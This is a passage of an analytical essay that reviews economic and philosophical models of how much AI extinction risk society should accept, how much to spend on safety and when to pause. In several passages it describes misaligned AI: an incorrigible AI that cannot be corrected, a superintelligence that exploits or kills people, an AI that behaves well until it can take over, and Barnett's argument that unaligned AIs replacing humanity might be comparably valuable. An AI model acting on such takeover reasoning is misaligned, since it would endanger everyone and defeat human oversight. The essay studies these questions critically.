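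The break-even risk also depends on how much growth AI would bring. Jones assumed 10 percent to give the technology the benefit of the doubt. If AI raised growth only from 2 to 3 percent, the break-even risk with γ at 2 would be 1.5 percent. The median estimates of the risk of catastrophe, 5 percent in the 2023 survey and 10 percent in the 2026 panel's rapid scenario, are both well above that. Even with 10 percent growth, they are about as high as the break-even risks for γ at 2 and 1.5, so higher incomes alone make a weak case for accepting the risk.

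### Longer lives

The last column of the table shows the results if AI also halves mortality, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. Jones describes this gain as "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both concern how much life there is. As people get richer, an extra year of life keeps its value and, if anything, becomes more valuable.

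Halving mortality lowers k from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes the future worth a third more even if nobody's standard of living changes. That alone justifies a risk of 25 percent. With γ at 2, adding 10 percent growth raises the break-even risk to 29 percent, but the faster growth contributes little, since the figure would be about 26 percent with the ordinary 2 percent growth.

But doubling the human lifespan is a lot to expect of AI. If AI added five years of life instead of a hundred, the break-even risk at γ = 2 would rise only from 4.9 to about 7 percent.

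The result also depends on whose lives the planner counts. The planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at each moment, and Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, so that population growth did not change, k would return to 2 percent and the whole increase from 4.9 to 29 percent would disappear. The planner would be adding up the wellbeing of the same number of people, equally well off, and their longer lives would not change the total.

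harsimony makes the opposite change and lets AI raise population growth directly, from 1 to 2 percent a year. The accepted risk is 52 percent if welfare rises in proportion to the number of people. It falls to 36 percent if each doubling of the population adds the same amount, and to 8 percent if extra people count for less still. So a large part of the case for accepting the risk could come from a view about population that has little to do with AI.

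But a person who considers only their own life, without counting future people, would also get 29 percent if they discounted their future at 1 percent a year and faced the death rates in the model. Bostrom's model of life expectancy starts from that point of view.

### What happens when the future counts for more

Lowering the discount rate gives more weight to later generations, which makes the planner more cautious when γ is 2 or 3 and mortality doesn't change. When Jones lowers k from 2 to 0.55 percent, the break-even risk for an AI that delivers infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with γ at 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent with γ at 3.

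The break-even risk approaches zero as the discount rate k does. Ordinary growth would bring people close to the welfare ceiling in a century or two anyway, so AI mainly gets them there sooner. With γ at 2, that head start is worth at most about 8 years of present welfare, however low the discount rate. V, the value of the future at risk, grows without limit as k falls, so at a low enough discount rate the planner is risking an almost endless future for a temporary gain.

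If AI also halves mortality, the result reverses. In Jones's example, k drops from 0.55 percent without AI to 0.05 percent with it. That makes the future about eleven times as valuable, so the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 91 percent, even with γ at 3.

The 91 percent figure deserves little weight, because it depends on half a percentage point of extra population growth continuing forever. After a thousand years, that extra growth would make the population almost 150 times as large. In Jones's second example, the number of births each year stays constant, and doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent without discounting. The drop from 91 to 50 percent suggests that the birth rate assumption matters a good deal, although Jones offers the example as evidence that it is unimportant.

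### Why Growiec and Prettner would rarely build

Growiec and Prettner use a similar model and reach a far more cautious conclusion. In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. The planner should build the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. With γ at 2, the limit is about 0.001 percent.

Growth of 30 percent ought to justify more risk than Jones's 10 percent, so Growiec and Prettner's thresholds are surprisingly low, mostly because they place a much higher value on life. Jones infers that value from what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and set wellbeing to zero at that minimum. Their thresholds imply that people start out consuming about 47,000 times the minimum, as if an average American could survive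 on roughly a dollar a year. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, compared with 6 years of consumption in Jones's model. Resetting the value to 6 and changing nothing else raises the threshold from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

Their conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe depends on both ordinary risk aversion and a value of life about 70 times higher than the one people reveal when they choose jobs or buy safer cars.

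In their results, a lower discount rate can either raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. With log utility, lowering the rate from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the acceptable risk from 34 to 88 percent, because faster growth keeps adding to wellbeing forever. With γ at 1.5, lowering the rate from 3 to 0.2 percent cuts the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent, because wellbeing soon approaches its upper limit.

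Their more useful addition is delayed danger. An AI might share human goals at first but not be corrigible, meaning people could not correct it if those goals turned out to be mistaken. For example, it might keep using an industrial process after people discovered that the process was slowly poisoning them. In the preferred case, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. If the danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never build the AI.

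If life is valued as Jones values it, 63 years would be enough instead of 196, so the planner would give up all of human history after about 2090 for six decades of riches. Few people would agree to that. The planner does mainly because of the 3 percent discount rate, which gives everything after those 63 years only about 15 percent of the total weight.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

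Suppose that companies will build the AI whatever a planner would prefer. The question is then how much to spend on making it safer. Jones answers it with a model in which people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which the danger either strikes or passes. As a first approximation, spending on safety divided by consumption should equal

effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

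Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The answer is 1.8 percent if effectiveness is only 0.01, the risk is 1 percent, and the rest of a person's life is worth 180 years of consumption.

The full model gives much higher figures. In its main case, the risk is 1 percent without any spending, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. This counts only the lives of people now alive. Including one future generation of the same size raises that level of spending to 29.5 percent.

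None of these effectiveness inputs comes from data, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The average recommended spending was 8.1 percent of GDP, and in 65 percent of the runs people should spend at least 1 percent. In a third of the runs people should spend nothing, because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it, so the first dollar saves less than a dollar's worth of life. In the main case the first dollar saves about $3 worth of life, but if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it would save only about 30 cents' worth.

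One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely grown since, but even a hundredfold increase would bring it to only $5 billion. Jones's figures are least secure on whether researchers could make good use of $300 billion, but the case for spending much more than the world does now is still strong because it holds in most of the simulations.

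By Growiec and Prettner's own figures, even people with log utility should give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. In an economy that grows by 30 percent a year, consumption would then stay only about seven years behind where it would otherwise be. But in the first year, people would have to live on an eighth of what they consume today, which would be below subsistence for many.

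Even unlimited spending might not lower the risk enough to justify building AI. If the risk started at 12 percent and spending could remove at most half of it, 6 percent would remain. With γ at 2 and no gain in life expectancy, that is above the break-even risk of 4.9 percent.

### Deaths, poverty and a single planner

Jones treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths in every calculation, so a 10 percent chance that everybody dies counts as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Each person faces a 10 percent risk either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different. If a tenth of the population died, more than 7 billion survivors could rebuild and have children, whereas extinction would leave nobody. Growiec and Prettner explain this feeling by arguing that natural selection should have made people more averse to dangers that threaten everyone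 at once, because a population can replace individuals who die. If the end of humanity counted as an additional loss equal to the wellbeing it destroyed, the break-even risk for γ at 2 would fall from 4.9 to 2.5 percent.

Only the difference in utility between life and death affects the result, so setting the utility of death at zero is less of a problem than it seems. If a catastrophe left people alive but halved the value of their future, the break-even risk would rise to about 9 percent.

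Using one planner to represent everyone is a problem because people of unequal wealth would accept different levels of risk. With γ at 2 and 10 percent growth, someone consuming half the US average would switch the AI on if the yearly extinction risk were below 4 percent. Someone consuming twice the average would do so only if it were below 0.8 percent. Jones notes that the poor would accept more risk because they have more to gain. That is true only if they share in the growth. The model assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, but people who got none of the growth would have no reason to accept any of the risk.

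The model breaks down at low incomes. With γ at 2, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less, and their lives would count as worse than death under the formula. The figures therefore describe a gamble for Americans, although the whole world would bear the risk. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and chief executives may decide for everyone, and they may be unusually willing to take risks.

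Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, questions this literature's assumption that misalignment leads to catastrophe. A superintelligence that cared nothing for people might still prefer to tax them, as a patient dictator does, because dead people produce nothing to tax. On this argument, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape to a rival one, and the AI is too short-sighted to protect its future income. If correct, the argument would lower p without changing p*. Its weak point is the assumption that people produce something the AI wants. If machines could do all work better and more cheaply, an AI might gain more by taking the land and energy people use than by taxing them.

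Finally, Jones's models assume that a planner who refuses AI faces no danger of extinction from anything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that stagnation is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist, since further progress may bring them under control. With γ at 2 and growth at 10 percent, if the world without AI faced Ord's remaining risk of 7 percent a century and AI removed all of it, the break-even risk would rise from 4.9 to about 8 percent.

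## People alive today, future generations and AIs

Jones's results depended heavily on whether longer lives also meant more people. Bostrom avoids that problem by counting only people who are alive now, and finds that superintelligence could raise their life expectancy even if it were quite likely to kill everyone. Someone who also counts future generations can accept all of Bostrom's factual claims and still refuse a 1 percent risk of extinction.

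Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient will probably live for some months, in growing danger. The operation could kill the patient at once, but success would bring many healthy years. In his view, people alive today are in a similar position, because aging and disease will kill most of them within a few decades. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

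### The arithmetic of the operation

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would produce medicine that keeps everybody's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy would then be 1 divided by 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching the AI has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

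(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 percent. In the terms of the break-even formula, V is 40 years and B is 1,360. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67 percent.

Bostrom works out what the person-affecting view implies. In the discussion that followed the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that this view is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. He also warns in the paper that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

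### How much depends on very long lives

The earlier estimate of five extra healthy years and 19 percent more output gave a break-even risk of 16 percent with the same V of 40 years. The increase to 97 percent comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. Bostrom calls that figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but nobody has yet shown that medicine can stop aging.

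The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to weaker assumptions. The right-hand column discounts future years of life for impatience alone, at 3 percent a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's later models. At that rate, 40 expected years are worth 18 years, and 1,400 are worth only 33.

| If AI goes well | p* without discounting | p* at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can expect 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
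| Everyone can expect 1,400 years, and life is twice as good | 99% | 72% |
| Everyone can expect 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| There is a 10% chance that everyone can expect 1,400 years; otherwise it stays at 40 | 77% | 7% |

The bottom row is probably the fairest test for someone who thinks a cure for aging is possible but unlikely. Without discounting, a 10 percent chance of the cure still justifies taking a very large risk. With discounting, the limit falls to 7 percent, between the 5 percent median in the 2023 survey and the 10 percent in the 2026 panel's rapid scenario. But 3 percent is a high discount rate for impatience alone. The British Treasury's guidance allowed only 0.5 percent for it, and at that rate the limit in the top row is 81 percent.

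People may also value their 900th year less than their 41st. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Under the curve he takes from health economics, a person would accept at most a 40 percent risk of death to double their remaining years. But the same person would accept a 93 percent risk for 1,400 years, so this effect matters less than discounting.

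Ordinary medicine might also stop aging within the lifetimes of people now alive. If the chance of that were 50 percent, people could expect to live another 720 years on average without superintelligence, instead of 40, and the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 49 percent. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would be a reason to wait longer, but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

### Who gains and who dies

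The level of AI risk worth accepting varies widely between people. If AI added 20 years to every life, someone with 8 years left should accept a risk of death of up to 71 percent, but someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 25 percent. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should favor faster AI development.

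As with Jones's point about the poor, this holds only if the worst-off share in the gains. If only a tenth of people got the 1,400 years and the rest got nothing, average life expectancy would be the same as in the bottom row of the table. The calculation would still favor going ahead at any risk up to 77 percent, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no benefit.

Bostrom rejects the view that a person who dies after about 70 has already had a full life and loses little. On that view, extra centuries of life hardly count, and the young have the most to lose from a gamble. His reasons include a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show how much they would value an eighth or ninth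 century.

One reader found a more disturbing implication in a footnote where Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If superintelligence were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 more years each, the average would be 42 more years, slightly above the present 40, so the simple model would favor it. Most people would call this mass murder. Yet anyone who cares even a little about future generations should think a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is worse, because the certain massacre would leave 240 million people to continue the species.

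Bostrom replied that the model shows which risks raise life expectancy, not which are acceptable, and that it leaves out distribution. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that letting technology progress is not, even if the two score the same in the model. This is a reasonable defense against the charge of endorsing a massacre, but it doesn't answer the point about future generations, whom the model excludes.

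### Children, posterity and consent

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that besides their own healthy years, people care about their children having happy lives and the world not ending. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors waiting longer, while concern for aging parents favors moving sooner. He said that accounting for the wish that the world not end would require a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he had set aside.

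The simple model can include that wish. Suppose people value humanity's survival as much as 40 years of their own lives. If AI would give them 60 years instead of 40, the break-even risk falls from 33 to 20 percent. If AI would cure aging and give them 1,400 years, the break-even risk falls only from 97 to 94 percent. So concern for humanity could decide the matter if AI's medical benefits were modest, but it would have to be far stronger to outweigh a cure for aging.

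It is unclear how strongly people care about humanity's survival. One participant cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the most direct way, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. The same participant argued that falling birth rates and slow progress on climate change also suggest weak concern. But people have fewer children for many reasons, and someone who does little about climate change may still be horrified by the idea of a world without people.

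Another participant asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned the same way. If ten generations in a row had each accepted a 30 percent risk of extinction for a chance at immortality, humanity would have had less than a 3 percent chance of surviving. A defender can reply that earlier generations had no method with a realistic chance of working. That is true, but the argument then depends on how strong the evidence is that this generation has one.

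The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is much harsher. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a defense in advance. If critics attack the reckless conclusions, Bostrom can say that they merely follow from the person-affecting view, but policymakers may still take them as advice. Häggström thinks an author is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later. When Kulveit made a similar complaint, Bostrom granted that people might well misuse the paper this way, and said the same was true of much of his other work.

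Häggström also doubts that the model describes what people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, and some of them might refuse only because they don't believe the offer. But it would be odd to tell people they should want the gamble because it raises their life expectancy.

Häggström's strongest objection is about consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom holds that one can analyze a choice without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient. That is true, but the doctor still needs the patient's permission. Even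 if 60 percent of people agreed, about 3.2 billion others would face a danger they had not accepted.

### What one percentage point is worth to the future

Bostrom is better known for defending the opposite priority. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its roughly 10¹³ stars supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

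This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more, because a delay loses a small slice of the future and extinction loses all of it. Suppose the settled galaxies could support people for a billion years, each living for a century:

- A ten-year delay costs about 10²² lives.
- A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting there is worth about 10²⁸ lives, or a million times as many.

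Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years, in line with the figure in the paper. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced that risk by just 1 in 100 million.

The comparison is this lopsided only if the future is very long. In the earlier example with a 7 percent risk of extinction in every century, the future was worth about 1,330 years, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about 13 years. Waiting can also add risks. But even 13 years is a long time in AI development, so someone who gives future people full weight doesn't need to believe that our descendants will settle other galaxies to favor a pause that would make AI noticeably safer.

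Häggström calls Bostrom's focus on living people very uncharacteristic, but Bostrom had already considered someone who cares mainly about existing people in the last section of *Astronomical Waste*. If none of them could live to enjoy the settled galaxies, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. If some of them might live that long, speed becomes important because they have to survive until the technology arrives. The 2026 paper quantifies this argument.

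The stakes for living people could also become astronomical. *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) adds that faster thinking might let people experience many years of life in one calendar year. A 1 percent chance of a million such years would be worth about 10,000 years to each person and would raise the break-even risk to 99.6 percent. The earlier worry about fanaticism therefore applies here too, since a huge but unlikely future can lead a person to accept almost any risk for their own sake, just as it can lead them to refuse almost any risk for the sake of strangers.

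### Whether people who may never exist count

Elliott Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, explains why intuitions conflict about whether it is bad not to create future people. A future person's life could contain the same joy, achievement and love that make our own lives valuable, and it seems strange to treat their absence as no loss. But if we decline to create someone, nobody is worse off, so the supposed wrong seems to have no victim.

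The person-affecting view also has a problem with ordinary long-term choices. As Bostrom notes, almost any large decision changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilizes which egg, so different policies produce different people. Suppose a government buries toxic waste that poisons a town in 2250, and the people of that town would never have been born under another policy. If their lives are still worth living, the government's choice has made none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that the government has not wronged them, which few people can accept.

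The impersonal view avoids this result, but the possible future population is so large that it leaves the 8 billion people alive today with almost no weight. *It's Good To Create Happy People* puts that population at 10⁵² or more, and cites a calculation in which each dollar spent on reducing existential risk adds 10 billion people to the expected total. A person could reasonably reject both extremes and give future people some weight, but less than present people. The acceptable risk from AI would then depend on how much weight future people get.

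### Whether AIs could take our place

A misaligned AI that killed all humans might go on to build a civilization of its own. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that this makes AI quite different from an asteroid, which could leave the Earth with no complex life. He argues that AIs might have experiences and satisfied preferences that matter as much as ours.

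Barnett asks what each of three moral views implies:

| What matters most | Is aligning AI valuable? | Is a long delay valuable? |
|---|---|---|
| As many happy beings as possible, of any kind | Unclear, perhaps neutral | Unclear, perhaps neutral |
| The survival of the human species | Yes | Yes, if AI poses any real risk to it |
| People alive now or soon | Yes | Probably not, if the risk is below 1 in 3 |

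Barnett finds the first and last of these convincing but rejects the middle one because it favors a species over its individual members. He thinks extinction would be bad mainly because everyone then alive would die, and that this would not be far worse than the same billions dying of old age over several decades. He therefore supports alignment research but generally opposes a pause.

The 1-in-3 figure relies on Jones's more permissive assumptions. Without them, the limit was about 5 percent. Barnett replies that anyone who dismisses life extension as speculative should dismiss extinction too, since both require very powerful AI. This is partly right, but the two are not equally hard. Someone could release a virus in a day, while a treatment for aging might need decades of trials to show that it worked.

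Barnett argues for the moral worth of unaligned AIs, partly on the grounds that they could be conscious. Octopuses and humans are probably both conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so consciousness may arise in many kinds of complex mind. An AI that loved making paperclips could be conscious and enjoy its work. Its goal may look silly, but so might a person's longing for a luxury watch. AIs also learn from human writing, so their values may be less alien than people fear. Humans mostly use their wealth for themselves and their families, so a future under human control would not necessarily contain more happiness.

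One commenter on the post accepts that some AIs could matter morally but disagrees with Barnett about where most value would come from. The commenter argues that in a very advanced civilization, it would probably come from deliberate attempts to create good lives, and very little would come from minds that happened to be useful for producing goods. Even if only a tenth of people cared about this, they might buy most of the computing power cheaply while the others competed for land and status. Barnett asks why humans should be more likely than AIs to try to create good lives. His critics' best answer is that we know some humans already want to, and that children inherit much of their parents' nature and culture, whereas nobody knows what an AI that had escaped human control would want.

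To see how much this matters, let a be the expected value of the AIs' future as a fraction of the human future it replaces. A catastrophe then destroys only the remaining 1 − a, and the break-even risk on the impersonal view becomes

p* = B / ((1 − a) × (V + B))

With V at 10,000 years and B at 50, p* is 0.5 percent if the AIs' lives are worth nothing. If there is a 50 percent chance that their future would be as good as ours and a 50 percent chance that it would be worthless, a is 0.5 and p* only doubles, to 1 percent. It reaches 5 percent when a is 0.9. So doubts about the AIs' worth keep the acceptable risk low, unless there is a fair chance that their future would be much better than ours. Barnett allows for that chance, but a person would need some evidence for it before risking humanity on it.

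On the person-affecting view, AIs that don't yet exist count for no more than unborn humans do, and if a machine civilization killed the people alive now, its flourishing would not make up for their deaths.

### Choosing without knowing who counts

Many people find each of these views partly convincing. One way to act on that uncertainty is to give each view a probability and average the results. The table below uses Bostrom's figures for the person-affecting view, with V at 40 years and B at 1,360. For the impersonal view, B is only 50, because people who live for centuries largely take the place of others who would have been born. Neither calculation gives any weight to AIs.

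| Probability that the impersonal view is right | p* if the future is worth 10,000 years | p* if it is worth 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 97% |
| 1% | 91% | 12% |
| 10% | 54% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.005% |

If we weight each moral view by its probability and by how much is at stake, a person who is 90 percent sure that only existing people count should still refuse a 2 percent risk when the future could be worth a million years of welfare. This method gives the most influence to the view with the most at stake, even when that view seems unlikely. It also assumes that a year of welfare means the same thing in both theories, which cannot be established from either theory.

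Bostrom mentions an alternative, the "moral parliament", in which the person-affecting view could be one caucus. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems, and the delegates negotiate. A view can't dominate just because it implies larger stakes. The delegates for living people would want a cure for aging soon, and the delegates for future people would want the lowest possible risk of extinction, so they would disagree over any AI with a 5 or 10 percent risk of causing extinction.

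But the two groups of delegates could make a deal. Both should support alignment research, and they could also support medical research on aging that doesn't require superintelligence. If that research succeeded, living people could wait much longer for safer AI. If it failed, the delegates would have to decide how many deaths from old age to accept for each reduction in risk.

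## What delay costs and what it buys

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent all these deaths, each year of delay would result in 62 million preventable deaths. But with 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay would therefore save lives on balance if it lowered the extinction risk from AI by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

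Even that threshold overstates the case for speed, because AI could prevent only some of those deaths. Better medicine does little about wars, and a cure might never reach people who live far from a clinic. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the threshold for a year's delay would fall to a 0.4-point reduction in risk. Slow clinical trials don't reduce the harm from delay, however. If treatments took 15 years to reach patients, starting a year later would still make them arrive a year later, and a year's worth of patients would miss out.

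While people wait for AI, they also go without the extra income from it, and pandemics and wars can still destroy them. In return, they get more safety research and a chance to discover AI's harms before the technology is widespread.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability p, and that safety research lowers p at a rate r per year. Meanwhile, people face a yearly risk m of dying from something else. The chance of living to see a successful launch after t years is

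e^(−mt) × (1 − p)

A little more waiting raises the chance of a successful launch at a yearly rate of r × p. Its cost is m × (1 − p), because dying early only loses the benefits of AI if the launch would have worked. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

r × p > m × (1 − p)

and the best time to launch is when p has fallen to m / (m + r).

The yearly risk of dying, m, should be compared with the rise in the chance of success, not with the percentage fall in AI risk. If p falls from 1 to 0.9 percent, the risk has fallen by a tenth, but the chance of success has risen only from 99 to 99.1 percent. Comparing m with the fall in risk would therefore mean waiting too long.

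According to Bostrom, a 2021 model by Binder has a version of this rule in which m is the risk of extinction from everything except AI. In Bostrom's version, m is a person's yearly risk of death. His version also counts the years people live before the launch and the small yearly risk, m₁, that remains afterward, so the best time to launch is when p reaches (m − m₁) / (m + r).

For example, suppose p starts at 50 percent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A person with 40 years left has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year in this model. The first year of waiting cuts the AI risk by 5 percentage points, and the chance of dying before launch offsets only about 1.25 points of that gain, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Each later year cuts the AI risk by less and the offset grows, until waiting stops being worthwhile after 9.4 years. At that point, which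 is the best launch date in the model, launching still has an 18.6 percent chance of killing everyone.

The 2.5 percent figure overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom gets it by dividing 1 by the 40 years that people have left on average, as if a child and a 90-year-old were equally likely to die this year. Among 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The real rate is about 0.8 percent, because most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of a few years.

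The next table applies the rule to an AI risk that starts at 10 percent. The last column counts only humanity's survival, and uses the 7 percent risk per century left after subtracting AI risk from Ord's estimates.

| Share of AI risk removed each year | Best wait if 2.5% of people die each year | Best wait if 0.8% die each year | Best wait if only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None |
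| 1% | None | None | 39 years |
| 10% | None | 4.5 years | 25 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0 year | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |

(The third column slightly overstates long waits, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.)

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an early launch. If safety research cuts the risk by 0.1 percent a year, a year of waiting takes a 10 percent risk down to 9.99 percent, which isn't worth even a small chance of dying first. If it cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, the risk is down to 1 percent after one year, and more waiting soon has little left to remove. Waiting longest makes sense at rates in between, when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to finish soon.

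If research barely reduces the risk, launching at once makes sense only for people who would rather take the gamble than never build the AI. In Bostrom's tables, a person who discounts future years at 3 percent and faces a 50 percent risk that never falls should never launch. If research removed 1 percent of that risk a year, the same person should wait 29 years. Someone who doesn't discount should launch immediately in that case.

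Nobody knows r, and the table shows how much depends on it. People can change it by funding more research or by requiring developers to act on the results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) similarly rejects the picture of AI as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A delay in which nobody does anything to make AI safer would only add deaths.

### Fast to capability, then a pause

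Safety progress probably won't be steady. Before general AI exists, researchers have to work with weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", a burst of progress that slows as researchers run out of easy problems.

In one of his scenarios, general AI is ready to launch, and pausing lowers the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year and 5 percent a year for the next five. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, and the following five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pause is about four months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and just over six years if it starts at 80 percent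 or more.

Bostrom then lets the planner choose how quickly to reach that point, and sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If general AI is five years away, the risk starts at 20 percent, and safety research removes 5 percent of that risk each year until then, the planner should get there as fast as possible and then pause for 1.3 years.

This depends heavily on the windfall. If researchers can learn nearly as much from today's models, rushing past them wastes useful time. The plan also schedules the pause for when stopping is hardest, because developers will have a finished product, impatient investors and competitors close behind. A government that planned to go fast and then pause might fail to pause.

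Bostrom also considers what developers could learn during a pause. In his model, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. If the risk stays the same between tests, a system with a 5 percent risk passes three in a row 86 percent of the time, one with a 10 percent risk 73 percent of the time, one with a 20 percent risk 51 percent of the time, and one with an 80 percent risk less than 1 percent of the time. Such tests can catch a very dangerous system, but they are poor at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They are useful only if the developer will keep waiting after a failure, so a launch rule that depends on the results is better than a date fixed in advance.

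A pause could also make things worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including research moving to secret military projects and a false alarm that makes people unwilling to pause later. He also says a short pause might never end, because each year the people in charge could have good reasons to wait one more year.

These dangers depend on how the pause happens. A company that uses up part of its lead over competitors can pause without any new government powers, and has to restart when someone catches up. An international ban could last much longer, but it needs inspectors and could become permanent. So the company's pause is safer if the main worry is never getting AI, and the international ban is safer if the main worry is getting it too soon.

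### Finding out what the harms are

Delay can provide information, but whether it does depends on how people learn about a technology. Suppose an AI product will bring benefits worth 1 unit a year for 40 years if it is safe. There is a 10 percent chance that it is unsafe, and adopting it everywhere would then do 100 units of irreversible harm and no good.

- Adopting it everywhere now is worth 26 units (90 percent of 40, minus 10 percent of 100).
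- If two years of outside research would reveal whether it is safe, waiting and then deciding is worth 34.2 (90 percent of 38).
- If only use can reveal the harm, two years of waiting teach nothing, and adopting it afterward is worth 24.2.
- If a two-year trial in a tenth of the economy would reveal the harm, running the trial first is worth 33.4.

A 2024 model by Acemoglu and Lensman resembles the second case. In the model, society learns about the dangers over time, so when harms are irreversible it should adopt the technology gradually and leave room to stop. If people could undo the harm at a cost of 5 units, adopting everywhere at once would be worth 35.5 units, and the reason for caution would disappear.

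Gans (2025) instead studies learning by use, which is closer to the last two cases. Hospitals may discover that a diagnostic system fails on certain patients only after doctors have used it on thousands of people. Holding the system back would delay that discovery along with the benefits. This is a good argument for early, limited use of products that can fail in small ways, but a much weaker one for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over, because a trial in a tenth of the economy would not reveal the danger.

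Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. They consider a company that decides how far to scale up a technology it cannot later scale back. The company may know things about the technology that the regulator doesn't, and may care too little about harm to others. Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's expansion in each period that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. For example, a regulator might let an AI run 1 percent of the country's power stations this year and plan to allow 5 percent next year, but lower the second figure if the first year goes badly.

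This policy provably gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however strongly it is tempted to take risks. The cap holds back a reckless company. If a company that shares society's basic interest in success goes slower than the cap allows, it probably has reason to expect bad news, and society gains from its caution. The regulator also never has an incentive to abandon the policy halfway through, which is not true of the other policies that offer the same guarantee.

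The proof covers one company and a regulator that can enforce the cap, but not a second company in another country. The regulator still has to decide how fast is safe, given what it knows.

### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could limit both danger and delay without knowing how productive safety research is. The danger must never rise above a set monthly ceiling, and no stage of AI development may arrive more than a year late, since a rival might otherwise catch up.

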